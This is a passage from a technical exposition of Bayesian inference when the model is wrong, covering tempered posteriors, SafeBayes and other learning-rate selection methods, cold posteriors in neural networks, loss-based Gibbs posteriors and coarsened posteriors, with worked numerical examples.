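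In the regression experiment, the 30-nat lead at about 90 observations would have had a probability below e^(−30) if the model and prior had been right. Grünwald and van Ommen could measure that lead because they had generated the data themselves and knew the closest model. An analyst who doesn't know it can't use the hypothesis that fits the data best, because that hypothesis always gives the data at least as high a probability as the predictive distribution, which averages over hypotheses. The analyst can instead estimate the parameters from separate data. The estimation error then adds to the apparent lead, by about k/2 nats on average for a correct model with k parameters and two datasets of equal size, so only a lead well above that is alarming.

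The coin analyst's model passes this check. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the predictive distribution scores 0.69 nats worse than the 45% hypothesis, because half its initial weight was on the 90% hypothesis. Hypercompression can reveal wrong hypotheses when they combine into a good forecast, but it can't detect a posterior that has settled on a bad hypothesis.

### Errors outside the data

No check can find an error that affects only situations absent from the data. If a relationship is straight for inputs between 0 and 1 but bends sharply above 1, a linear model fitted only to inputs in that range will pass every test. Held-out data don't help when they come from the same source. If an analyst had held out a tenth of the responses to the Facebook vaccine survey, the rest would have predicted them very well. The official vaccination figures exposed the survey's error because they included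 people who hadn't responded to it.

General guarantees about prediction, such as the 0.69-nat limit on the coin analyst's extra log loss, don't help either. Gelman and Shalizi note that results of this kind concern only past performance and imply nothing about unobserved cases. Similarly, a robot that tests whether its reward hypotheses explain a person's corrections can discover a missing feature only if that feature has affected the corrections.

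Some questions can't be answered from the data. In an example from Belot, an agent can learn from repeated tosses whether a coin favours heads or tails, but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. A wrong belief about the denomination doesn't affect the agent's forecasts of the tosses.

### After a failed check

A failed check may not matter for the conclusion. A sensitivity analysis can help show whether it does: the analyst fits other plausible models to the same data and sees how much the answer changes. Jewson warns that parameters in different models often have no common meaning, which makes their posteriors hard to compare, and mentions checking the stability of the predictions instead. If the answer changes a lot, the likelihood needs to be re-examined.

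Gelman and Shalizi argue that the next step is to revise the model, which happens outside Bayes' rule. One of their examples is a study by Gelman and colleagues of how income affects voting in the United States. The first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. After the researchers let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

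In another example, Gelman and King modelled the redrawing of electoral districts as shifting the balance between the parties by a constant amount. A graph again showed that the model did not fit the data. The revised model led to a completely different conclusion, that redrawing mainly reduced bias towards either party.

The objection is that this step has no Bayesian justification. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who holds that significance tests without a specific alternative "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". He says that anyone willing to consider other models should include them in the prior from the start. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every model that might be correct, and that they themselves keep finding more that they can't dismiss. This is a convincing reason to allow revision, but it doesn't explain how much belief a new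 hypothesis deserves when the analyst invented it to fit data already seen.

Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed rules for adding hypotheses that standard updating would leave at probability zero. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, prove that these rules lose the guarantee of converging to the truth, even after the true hypothesis has been added. Convergence can fail when false hypotheses, each tailored to past data, keep being added without end. They repair the rules by limiting the prior weight of new hypotheses and giving them no credit for data that came in before they were proposed.

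Suppose the coin analyst adds the 60% hypothesis after the first 100 flips, with a weight of 1%. If those flips counted in its favor, its probability would jump to 65%. Under the repair it stays at 1%, and the new hypothesis needs about 100 more flips to become as probable as the 45% hypothesis. That delay seems reasonable, since it protects against hypotheses made to fit the data. But the rule applies only after someone has proposed a new hypothesis, and Sterkenburg and de Heide don't try to explain when to look for one or where it should come from.

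## Tempering the likelihood and choosing the learning rate

An analyst who knows that a model is wrong but has no better one can keep it and give the data less weight. The *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid\theta)^{\eta}$$

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and η = 0 returns the prior. With η = 1/4, four observations count as much as one does in ordinary Bayes. After 60 heads in 100 flips, this lowers the coin analyst's odds favoring 45% over 90% from 3.6 × 10¹¹:1 to about 770:1.

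### Correcting the spread

Tempering multiplies the curvature of the log-likelihood by η, so in large samples the posterior covariance becomes H⁻¹/(ηn). In the normal example with assumed variance 1 and true variance 4, setting η = 1/4 doubles the posterior's standard deviation, which then matches that of the sample mean. The coverage of the 95% interval rises from 67% to 95%.

The ideal η in this example is the assumed variance divided by the true one, as Wu and Martin (2020) note in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. If the true variance were 0.25, the ideal η would be 4, which would make the posterior narrower instead of wider.

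For a single parameter, η = H/V always gives the right spread in large samples. For several parameters, the tempered covariance can match the sandwich covariance only if V is a multiple of H, which is why Jewson warns about using a single power. For example, an analyst might fit a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance to data from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. At η = 1, the interval for the mean is correct, but the 95% interval for the variance covers the true variance only 78% of the time. Correcting the variance interval requires η = 0.4, which makes the interval for the mean 58% wider than it should be.

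### Why a small enough η restores consistency

Tempering can also help a posterior that has settled on bad hypotheses, as in the regression with noise-free points. Grünwald and van Ommen explain why by constructing a different model. Write θ* for the parameter of the closest model, and define for every θ

$$p^{(\eta)}(y\mid\theta)=p^*(y)\left(\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y\mid\theta^*)}\right)^{\eta}$$

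An analyst can't compute these reweighted distributions, because they depend on the unknown p* and θ*, but the argument only requires that they exist. At θ = θ* the ratio is 1, so the reweighted distribution is the true distribution p*. In Bayes' rule, the factors p*(y) and p(y | θ*)^η are the same for every θ and cancel, so the ordinary posterior in the reweighted model is the tempered posterior in the original one.

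This works only if the reweighted distributions are genuine probability distributions. Their probabilities must add up to at most 1, which means that for every θ

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y\mid\theta^*)}\right)^{\eta}\right]\le 1$$

If the sum is below 1, an extra outcome that never happens can take the remainder. The same expectation, with α in place of η, appeared in the bound on a single rival's chance of being ahead. For the 60% coin and the 90% hypothesis, the expectation stays at or below 1 for η up to about 0.428. With η = 0.25, the reweighted 45% hypothesis gives heads its true probability of 60%. The reweighted 90% hypothesis gives heads 71.4%, tails 26.1% and the extra outcome 2.5%. In the normal example with true variance 4, the condition holds exactly when η is at most 1/4, which is also the value that corrects the coverage.

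If a model contains the truth, its best member has zero divergence from the truth, so no mixture of members can be closer. Bad hypotheses then cannot keep their weight by combining into a good forecast, and the usual consistency theorems apply. A smaller learning rate η slows learning, roughly in proportion to 1/η, so Grünwald and van Ommen expect the best η to be just below the largest one that meets the condition.

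Sometimes no positive η satisfies the inequality. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, call it the *central condition* and study it for generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. They prove that some positive η satisfies it when the model's noise distribution is wrong, if extreme outcomes are exponentially rare. Yes-or-no outcomes always meet this requirement, but heavy-tailed ones may not.

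### SafeBayes

The largest safe η depends on the unknown truth, so the analyst has to estimate it. The obvious Bayesian approach is to treat η like any other unknown, and choose the value for which the predictive distribution gives the data the highest probability. This is the same as minimising the total log loss of the successive forecasts,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[p(y_i\mid\theta)\bigr]$$

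where θ is drawn from the tempered posterior based on the first i − 1 observations. SafeBayes, an algorithm that Grünwald introduced in 2012, minimises a slightly different total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[-\ln p(y_i\mid\theta)\bigr]$$

It works as follows:

1. List some candidate values of η. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each candidate and each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations only.
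3. Find the average log loss on the new observation of hypotheses drawn at random from that posterior.
4. Add up these losses and choose the η with the smallest total. If there is a tie, take the largest η.

The two totals differ only in whether the averaging comes before or after the logarithm. Averaging first scores the mixture, so it rewards hypercompression. In the earlier invented example, an η that kept the mixture would get a better predictive score, because the mixture had a lower log loss than the closest model. SafeBayes would score that η by the loss of a typical member of the mixture, 27.7 nats per observation. The SafeBayes score is low only if most hypotheses in the posterior forecast well individually.

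In the regression experiment, SafeBayes consistently chose η below 1 and quickly settled on the right number of variables. Allowing 100 variables instead of 50 made hardly any difference. SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach the same squared error, which is reasonable when half the points carry little information. With the correct model, it was only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. In a version with a fixed set of 50 variables, choosing η by the predictive score failed badly. Leave-one-out cross-validation also failed with log loss, but gave good predictions with squared error.

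De Heide and colleagues tried a lasso prior, which favours small coefficients and had worked on the original version of the problem. On a modified version with 50 data points, ordinary Bayes (η = 1) overfitted again, while η = 0.25 gave excellent results. With ordinary Bayes, the predictive variance was small near the data points and large elsewhere. At η = 0.25 it was almost the same everywhere, as it is for every member of the model. This supports the hypercompression explanation, because the mixture almost returns to the model when η is small enough. De Heide and colleagues also report two real datasets on which tempering did much better than ordinary Bayes.

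The method is expensive. With 25 candidates and 100 observations, it requires 2,500 posteriors.

### Matching information, the bootstrap or coverage

SafeBayes looks for an η that makes the posterior concentrate in the right place, which need not be the η that gives correct intervals. Wu and Martin compare it with three other methods:

- *Matching information*, by Holmes and Walker, measures how much an observation changes the prior. It chooses η so that the expected change equals the change ordinary Bayes would produce if the closest model were true.
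- *Matching the bootstrap*, by Lyddon and colleagues, matches the posterior's spread to that of estimates from randomly reweighted versions of the data. For one parameter, this gives η = H/V in large samples.
- *Calibrating coverage*, by Syring and Martin, draws many new datasets from the original one with replacement and computes a 95% credible region from each. It adjusts η until 95% of these regions contain the estimate from the original data.

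In the normal example, calibrating coverage and matching the bootstrap kept coverage at 95% however wrong the assumed variance was. SafeBayes and matching information lost coverage as the error grew.

A short calculation shows why matching information falls short. With assumed variance 1 and true variance 4, it aims for

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{1+\tau^2}{4+\tau^2}}$$

where τ² is the average squared distance between the true mean and values drawn from the prior. This is never below 1/2, so coverage can't exceed about 83%, and a vague prior pushes η towards 1.

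Wu and Martin also simulated a regression with four coefficients and very uneven noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the 5% of observations with the highest values of the first variable, 0.01 for the lowest 5%, and 0.1 for the rest. The averages over 1,000 datasets were:

| Method | η, 100 observations | Coverage of 95% region | η, 400 observations | Coverage of 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
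| Calibrating coverage | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Matching information | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Matching the bootstrap | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Matching the bootstrap gave an η above 1 when it should have been about one half. The squared error of the estimated coefficients was the same for all four methods, because η here affects the posterior's spread but hardly moves its centre. When the errors were heavy-tailed but unrelated to the explanatory variables, coverage was still too low with bootstrap matching and close to 95% with the other methods.

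Wu and Martin conclude that calibrating coverage is the best of the four methods and worth the extra computation. Martin helped develop that method, and it targets coverage, which is also the main criterion in the comparison. No one has yet proved that it gives valid coverage in general. Still, the differences in the table are large, and it looks like the best choice for an analyst who wants reliable intervals.

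None of the four methods helped enough in the last example. The aim was to estimate how much a diagnostic measure, such as blood pressure, has to improve before patients are more likely than not to say that a treatment worked. The analyst used logistic regression, but the true curve relating improvement to patients' answers had a different shape. In the most severe case, coverage fell from about 74% with 100 patients to 23–29% with 400, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. With 400 patients, the typical error of the estimate was about 0.5, but the intervals extended only about 0.35 on either side.

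### What tempering leaves unchanged

The ordinary and tempered posteriors concentrate on the same point if both are consistent, since tempering doesn't change which hypothesis has the smallest expected loss. Mildner's theorem gives the same target even if η changes with the sample size, as long as ηn grows fast enough. The coin analyst will end up certain of 45% with any fixed η above zero.

Tempering is therefore a poor remedy for a biased sample. In the Facebook vaccine survey, η = 1/4 would widen the 95% interval from about 0.2 percentage points on either side to 0.4, but the error was 17 points. The interval would reach the official figure only if η were about 1/9,000, which would treat 250,000 responses as if they were 28.

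Forecasts change even less with η. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that once the posterior concentrates, the predictive distribution is almost the same for every η in a fixed range above zero, whether or not the model is correct. It approaches the forecast of the single best-fitting hypothesis, which doesn't depend on η.

In the normal example with 100 readings, the predictive distribution has variance 1 + 1/(100η), which is 1.01 at η = 1 and 1.04 at η = 1/4. The next reading actually has variance 4. Tempering corrects the interval for the mean, but it raises the coverage of the 95% interval for the next reading only from 67% to 68%. McLatchie and colleagues mention a proposal by Wu and Martin to temper each hypothesis's forecast as well. This works in the example because raising a normal density with variance 1 to the power 1/4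 and rescaling it gives a normal density with variance 4.

This is consistent with the regression results. With 50 variables and 100 observations, the ordinary posterior had not yet concentrated, so the theorem does not apply. McLatchie and colleagues also find that η can matter in small samples when the model is correct. In an experiment with yes-or-no outcomes, some datasets of 100 observations had a clearly best value of η.

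### When the data choose η

If many values of η forecast equally well, forecasting accuracy is a poor way to choose between them. McLatchie and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose η for small normal samples, and usually got either zero or infinity. At infinity, the posterior puts all its probability on the best-fitting hypothesis.

*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a regression with a few variables. When the model was correct, cross-validation of the predictive distribution gave an effectively infinite η for about half of the large datasets. When the model left out a relevant variable, the selected η shrank roughly like 1/n.

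The omitted variable raised the noise variance from the assumed 1 to 2, so η = 1/2 would have given correct intervals. Cross-validation probably chose much smaller values because a very wide posterior adds variance to the forecasts, which makes up for the missing noise. The η chosen by SafeBayes settled near a constant. On subsamples of 5,000 from a 1988 survey of American men's wages, SafeBayes chose η close to 1, while cross-validation of the predictive distribution always chose infinity.

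For smooth models with finitely many parameters, Ray and colleagues prove what happens when η depends on the data and shrinks towards zero:

- If η stays well above 1/n, the posterior is approximately normal around the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance H⁻¹/(ηn).
- If η also stays well above 1/√n, the posterior mean is as accurate as the maximum likelihood estimate in large samples.

The posterior mean differs from the maximum likelihood estimate by an amount of order 1/(ηn), while sampling error is of order 1/√n. The difference is negligible only if η is much larger than 1/√n. For 10,000 observations, the thresholds 1/n and 1/√n are around 0.0001 and 0.01. Under these results, an analyst can tune η without losing the normal approximation, but correct coverage still requires the right η.

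Another method is to choose the smallest η for which a posterior predictive check doesn't reject the model (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024, *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*). This gave promising results on a complicated model of how word meanings change. But Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that the check can't identify η in standard Gaussian linear models.

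If the analyst treats the noise variance as known and uses a flat prior on the coefficients, the p-value is the same for every η. It depends only on where the sum of squared residuals, divided by the assumed variance, falls in a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. In the normal example with 100 readings, this scaled sum is about 400, whereas across simulated datasets it averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14. The check therefore rejects every η, including the ideal 1/4. If the true variance were 0.25, the scaled sum would be about 25, and the check would accept every candidate. The method would then return the smallest candidate η, although the ideal is 4.

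With an unknown variance and the standard noninformative prior, the p-value depends on η, the sample size and the number of coefficients, but not on the data. The method therefore chooses η without using the observations. In Le's simulations it chose η = 0.1, and the resulting 90% predictive intervals covered 97–99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from η = 1. Informative priors and other kinds of noise make the p-value depend on the data, but Le cautions that this alone doesn't make the method reliable.

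### Cold posteriors in neural networks

Most of the research on tempering aims to make posteriors wider, but Bayesian neural networks often predict better with narrower ones. Such a network has a prior on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and averages its predictions over the posterior. Researchers in this field usually describe tempering by a temperature T, and raise the prior to the same power as the likelihood:

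$$\pi_T(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\ \propto\ \Bigl[\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid\theta)\Bigr]^{1/T}$$

A *cold posterior* has T below 1, which corresponds to η above 1. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues drew attention to the *cold posterior effect*, the finding that lowering T below 1 improves predictions. This effect is puzzling because T = 1 should be best if the model, the prior and the computation are all correct.

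Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, review three main explanations of the cold posterior effect. One is that the likelihood may assume more label noise than image datasets contain, because people filter and clean them. The data should then get extra weight, as in the normal example with true variance 0.25. Training also often uses altered copies of the images (data augmentation). Izmailov and colleagues found that augmentation caused most of the effect in their experiments, but Nabarro and colleagues still saw the effect after treating augmentation in a principled Bayesian way.

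Others attribute the effect to the prior, which usually gives every weight an independent normal distribution and may favour implausible networks. Fortuin and colleagues found that priors better suited to the network's architecture can improve predictions and change the strength of the effect.

The third explanation is that nobody can compute the posterior of a modern network exactly, and the approximations introduce errors. For example, the mean-field method treats all the weights as independent. Odgers and colleagues showed that it can make predictions too uncertain, which cooling then corrects.

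Cheng and colleagues tested the last two explanations on three standard image datasets, without augmentation. They combined several approximation methods with four families of priors and lowered the temperature from 1 to 10⁻⁷. The prior family made little difference to the results, which depended heavily on the approximation method. Mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect. Results varied for the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights.

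This is good evidence that computation contributes to the effect in practice. It doesn't rule out the prior as another cause, because all four families were simple and had fixed settings. It also can't show whether the exact posterior would benefit from cooling, since every method compared was approximate.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) suggests how to reconcile these results with the research on small η. It argues that a wrong model or prior produces the cold posterior effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits even the training data poorly. A posterior that underfits needs a higher η, whereas the ordinary posterior in the regression with noise-free points overfitted and needed a lower one. The thesis also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior with a different likelihood and prior, so cooling can be consistent with Bayesian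 inference.

The effect also occurs in agents that learn by trial and error. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian agents on simplified Atari games at five temperatures, with 50 runs each, and the agents performed clearly better at lower temperatures. This is surprising because such agents also use the posterior's uncertainty, which cooling understates.

The debate remains open, and the effect probably has several causes. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the approximation method and tune the temperature on held-out data before spending much time on simple priors. This is sensible advice for improving predictions, but tuning the temperature this way does not guarantee that the posterior's spread is a valid margin of error.

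## Replacing the likelihood with a loss function

Tempering changes how fast the posterior learns, but to change what it learns about, the analyst needs a different loss. Someone who wants to know a median, for example, can score each candidate value by its distance from the data without assuming that the data follow any particular distribution. The general formula is

$$\pi_\ell(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\,\exp\Bigl\{-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,y_i)\Bigr\}$$

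where ℓ(θ, y) is the loss of candidate θ on observation y. Statisticians call the result a *generalized posterior* or *Gibbs posterior*. If ℓ is the log loss, it is the tempered posterior, and with η = 1 it is ordinary Bayes.

### Bayes' rule as a minimisation

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derive this formula by treating the posterior as something the analyst chooses. A good choice q gives low average loss on the data and stays close to the prior. Writing L(θ) for the total loss, the quantity to minimise is

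$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(\theta)]+D(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The solution takes two lines. Let Z be the average of e^(−ηL(θ)) under the prior, and let q* be the generalized posterior, π(θ)e^(−ηL(θ))/Z. Then

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_q[L(\theta)]+\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)e^{-\eta L(\theta)}}\right]=D(q\,\|\,q^*)-\ln Z$$

Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q = q*, so q* is the unique minimiser.

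For the coin analyst with six heads and four tails, the objective is 8.51 nats with the equal prior weights and 7.88 with all the weight on the 45% hypothesis. The ordinary posterior, which puts 93% on that hypothesis, gives the minimum of 7.81.

Jewson points out that this reading gives the ordinary posterior a meaning even when the model is wrong, because the minimisation doesn't require a true hypothesis. It does require accepting that these two terms are the right ones to minimise. Average loss is a natural measure of fit, but using KL divergence for the other term needs an argument.

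Bissiri and colleagues argue from *coherence*, the requirement that updating on observations one at a time gives the same result as updating on them together. The exponential formula is coherent because multiplying e^(−a) by e^(−b) gives e^(−(a+b)). Bissiri and colleagues also prove that KL divergence is the only coherent penalty within a broad family. For example, suppose two hypotheses start with equal weights, and on each of two observations the first has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 0.5. If the penalty is half the chi-squared distance, Σ(q − π)²/π, one joint update gives the first hypothesis a weight of 75.0%, but two successive updates give it 74.2%. With KL divergence and η = 1, both methods give 73.1%.

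McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, derive KL divergence by requiring that two unrelated problems have the same answers whether the analyst solves them jointly or separately. They caution that this is unreasonable when the parts of a problem interact, as in dependent time series or networks. The formula may still work there, because Mildner's convergence results don't assume coherence and cover losses that aren't sums over observations.

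### Estimating a median

Suppose five patients at a clinic wait 1, 3, 6, 12 and 28 minutes. The median is 6 and the mean is 10.

| Candidate | Total absolute error | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 36 | 554 |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 474 |

A normal likelihood with a standard deviation of 10 minutes turns the squared errors into odds of e^(80/200), or about 1.5 to 1, in favour of 10 minutes. Absolute loss with η = 0.1 turns the absolute errors into odds of e^(0.1 × 4), also about 1.5 to 1, in favour of 6 minutes.

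As data accumulate, each posterior concentrates more tightly around its own value. If waits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, which has many short waits and a few long ones, the normal model's posterior concentrates around 10 minutes and the absolute-loss posterior around the median, 6.9 minutes. The mean is the right figure for calculating the total time patients spend waiting, but it is a poor guide to what a typical patient should expect, since 63% of patients wait less than that.

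Absolute loss is equivalent to the Laplace model from the courier example, and the losses for other quantiles correspond to asymmetric Laplace distributions. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) notes that real data are unlikely to follow such a distribution. Treating the formula as a loss lets the analyst use it without claiming that the data follow that distribution.

A direct loss helps more when a wrong model would misplace the target. In the earlier medical example, logistic regression gave the wrong threshold for a worthwhile improvement, and tempering couldn't correct it. Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, instead count the patients for whom a threshold predicts the wrong answer. The threshold with the fewest expected errors is the target by definition, so the analyst doesn't need to know the shape of the curve.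 They report that logistic regression was often biased on this problem, while a flexible model of the curve often gave less precise estimates.

*Gibbs posterior inference on multivariate quantiles* (2020) describes a similar gain for a median in several dimensions. On a real dataset where normality was doubtful, the loss-based posterior had a lower loss on new data than a Bayesian analysis that assumed normality.

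### Outliers and the β-divergence

Sometimes the analyst wants to keep the model but make it less sensitive to outliers. Log loss, −ln p, grows without bound as p approaches zero. Under a normal model, an observation's influence on the estimated mean is proportional to its distance from the mean, so a single extreme observation can shift the estimate by any amount.

The β-divergence is an alternative to KL divergence that limits this pull. Its loss, as *β-Cores* (2020) gives it, is

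$$\ell_\beta(\theta,y)=-\frac{\beta+1}{\beta}\,p(y\mid\theta)^{\beta}+\int p(z\mid\theta)^{1+\beta}\,dz,\qquad \beta>0$$

As β approaches zero, this loss becomes log loss plus a constant. For larger β, the first term approaches zero when p does, so even an extremely improbable observation has only a limited loss. Each observation's pull on θ, found by differentiating the loss, is its pull under log loss multiplied by p(y | θ)^β, apart from a constant factor and a term that is the same for every observation. With a normal model and β = 0.5, a reading six standard deviations from the centre gets about 1/8,000 of the weight of a reading at the centre.

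Suppose 90% of readings come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rest are recording errors at 10. The estimated mean settles on 1 under log loss and almost exactly on 0 under the β-loss with β = 0.5. Errors at 3 are harder to tell from real readings, and the estimate then settles on 0.30 under log loss and 0.07 under the β-loss.

The traditional Bayesian remedy for outliers is a model with heavier tails, such as Student's t distribution. *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) objects that such a model treats outliers as part of the process being modelled, which changes the target of the inference. *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (2023) adds that with a robust loss, the analyst does not have to describe possible outliers in advance.

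This robustness makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If the normal model is correct, β = 0.5 raises the variance of the estimated mean by 19%, and β = 0.1 by about 1%. The increase grows quickly with the number of dimensions. For a mean with 100 independent coordinates, β = 0.5 makes the variance about 400 times as large, because the weights vary so much that a few observations dominate the estimate.

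A robust loss can also cause harm when the unusual observations are real. The insurer's Poisson model settled on the correct average of 0.5 claims per household. With β = 0.5 it would settle on about 0.01, because the loss gives almost no weight to the 10% of households that make five claims each. The insurer would set aside about a fiftieth of the money it needs.

### A loss has no natural scale

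The probabilities in a likelihood must sum to one, which fixes the scale of the log loss. Other losses have no such constraint, and multiplying a loss by a constant changes the posterior's width just as changing η does.

Suppose the clinic records 100 waits and uses absolute loss with η = 1 and a flat prior. With waits in minutes, the posterior for the median has a standard deviation of about 0.3 minutes. Recording the same waits in seconds makes every loss 60 times as large, and the standard deviation falls to 0.04 minutes. In hours, it rises to about 2.4 minutes. Across repeated samples, the sample median has a standard deviation of about 1 minute, so the 95% posterior interval covers the true median about 46% of the time with waits in minutes and 6% with waits in seconds.

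The rule η = H/V from the previous section gives the correct η, which is 0.1 for waits in minutes. H, the curvature of the expected loss, is 0.1 per minute, twice the density of waits at the median. V, the variance of the slope, is 1 because the slope is always +1 or −1.

Martin and Syring point out that the data carry no direct information about η, so Bayes' rule can't estimate it. An analyst can make η estimable by assuming a Laplace distribution and treating its scale, 1/η, as another unknown. For the clinic, this gives η ≈ 0.14 when time is measured in minutes, and coverage is 90% in any units. But the remaining error comes from the Laplace assumption, which the loss was supposed to make unnecessary. The usual alternative is to choose η as in a tempered posterior, for example by calibrating coverage.

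In *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (October 2026), Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya measured how much a badly chosen η matters for models that give only the relative probabilities of outcomes. Turning relative probabilities into a likelihood requires a sum over every possible outcome, which is often infeasible. One of their models, of a 10 × 10 grid with three possible states per cell, has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ outcomes. The *discrete Fisher divergence* avoids the sum by using ratios between the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes, in which the sum cancels.

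The simulated grids favoured one of the three states, but the fitted model left this preference out. In each of 500 replications, the researchers calibrated η using 100 resampled datasets and then multiplied it by factors from a quarter to four. With 150 grids per dataset, the 95% intervals had this coverage:

| Learning rate, relative to the calibrated value | Coverage |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 99.8% |
| 1 | 94.8% |
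| 4 | 67.8% |

Quadrupling η halves the width of the interval, which in theory lowers coverage to 67%, close to the last result. Intervals from a likelihood-based method also covered that method's own target too rarely.

Calibration was less successful in a second experiment, which fitted a three-parameter model to pairs of counts. With 1,000 observations and one kind of misspecification, the calibrated intervals covered two of the parameters at least 99% of the time and the third 95.6% of the time. As with tempering, a single η may not suit every parameter. Wang and colleagues propose a method without η, which reweights the observations so that the average slope of the loss is zero at each candidate θ, and favours candidates that need little reweighting. In this model, its coverage was 93–95% with 1,000 observations, but about 90% for some parameters with 200.

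Even a perfectly calibrated interval is calibrated only for the value that minimizes the expected loss. Wang and colleagues fit a Poisson model to counts from a geometric distribution with mean 1. Minimizing log loss gives a rate of 1, but minimizing the discrete Fisher divergence gives 1.5. With η = 1, the 95% interval covers 1.5 only 43% of the time. Setting η = 1/12 raises the coverage to 95%, but 1.5 is still the wrong answer for anyone who wants the average count.

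### Is the result still a belief?

McAlinn and Takanashi object that most loss-based posteriors are not beliefs about anything. They prove that a generalized posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if ηℓ is the log loss of some likelihood, apart from a term that depends only on the data. If the total of e^(−ηℓ(θ, y)) over all possible observations y is finite and the same for every θ, dividing by that total gives a likelihood. Absolute loss meets this condition, with a total of 2/η. The β-loss for a normal mean does not, because it levels off for distant observations, which makes the total infinite.

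McAlinn and Takanashi call a posterior with no matching likelihood a *decision posterior*. It is a rule for picking θ at random, and its "prior" is a default rule instead of an opinion. It also can't support the usual Bayesian comparison of models, because adding 10 to one model's total loss at every θ leaves its posterior unchanged but divides its apparent evidence by e^(10η). They recommend comparing the models' predictions on new data instead. They also note that someone who cared only about expected loss would put all the weight on the best θ. Spreading the weight makes sense only if departing from the default rule carries its own penalty.

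Bissiri and colleagues would answer that a median is a real unknown quantity. People can have beliefs about it before the data arrive, so there must be a rational way to update them, and coherence determines the form of that update. They add that ordinary Bayesian inference about a parameter also has no clear meaning when the model is known to be false. This is a fair point about the target, but a degree of belief must have a definite strength, and coherence holds for every η. It therefore gives no basis for deciding which of two analysts, one using η = 0.1 and the other η = 1, is too confident.

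In Martin and Syring's view, a Gibbs posterior is useful only if its conclusions are reliable over repeated samples, however it is defined. This seems a better defence than coherence, which they don't rely on. It justifies reading a calibrated posterior's spread as a margin of error, but not using its probabilities as betting odds. Anyone who wants real beliefs about a median can put a prior on the whole distribution of the data and work out what it implies for the median, though this requires a much more complicated model.

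McAlinn and Takanashi accept loss-based updating as a coherent way to make decisions. They ask users to report the loss and its units, their method for choosing η, and whether they interpret the result as a belief or a decision rule.

### Knowing the loss in advance

These methods all require someone to choose the loss before the analysis. The clinic's manager has to decide whether the mean or the median wait matters, and recording more waits can't answer that question. A statistician can often ask the client, or take the loss from the decision being made.

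An agent that learns a reward function can't choose the right loss in advance, because it is still trying to learn what the person counts as a loss. It could score reward hypotheses by something other than log loss, such as how many of the person's choices each one predicts wrongly, but this replaces one assumption about how choices reveal values with another. A robust loss might even give almost no weight to a rare choice, such as refusing a dangerous shortcut, that reveals more about the person's values than many routine ones.

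## Coarsened posteriors, bagged posteriors and cut models

A new loss function helps only if the analyst knows which quantity to estimate. Other repairs keep the original likelihood. Coarsening requires a guess at how far the data differ from the model, and cut models require a judgement about which part of the model to distrust. Bagging requires neither, but it needs independent observations to resample.

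### Conditioning on data close to the observed data

Bayes' rule conditions on the event that the model produced exactly the observed data. If the data are a distorted version of what the model describes, that event never happened. Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, define the *coarsened posterior* by conditioning only on the observed data being close to an idealised sample that does come from the model. "Close" means that the KL divergence D between the frequencies in the two samples is below a threshold R. The analyst rarely knows the right threshold, so R has an exponential prior with mean 1/α. A large α means a small expected distortion.

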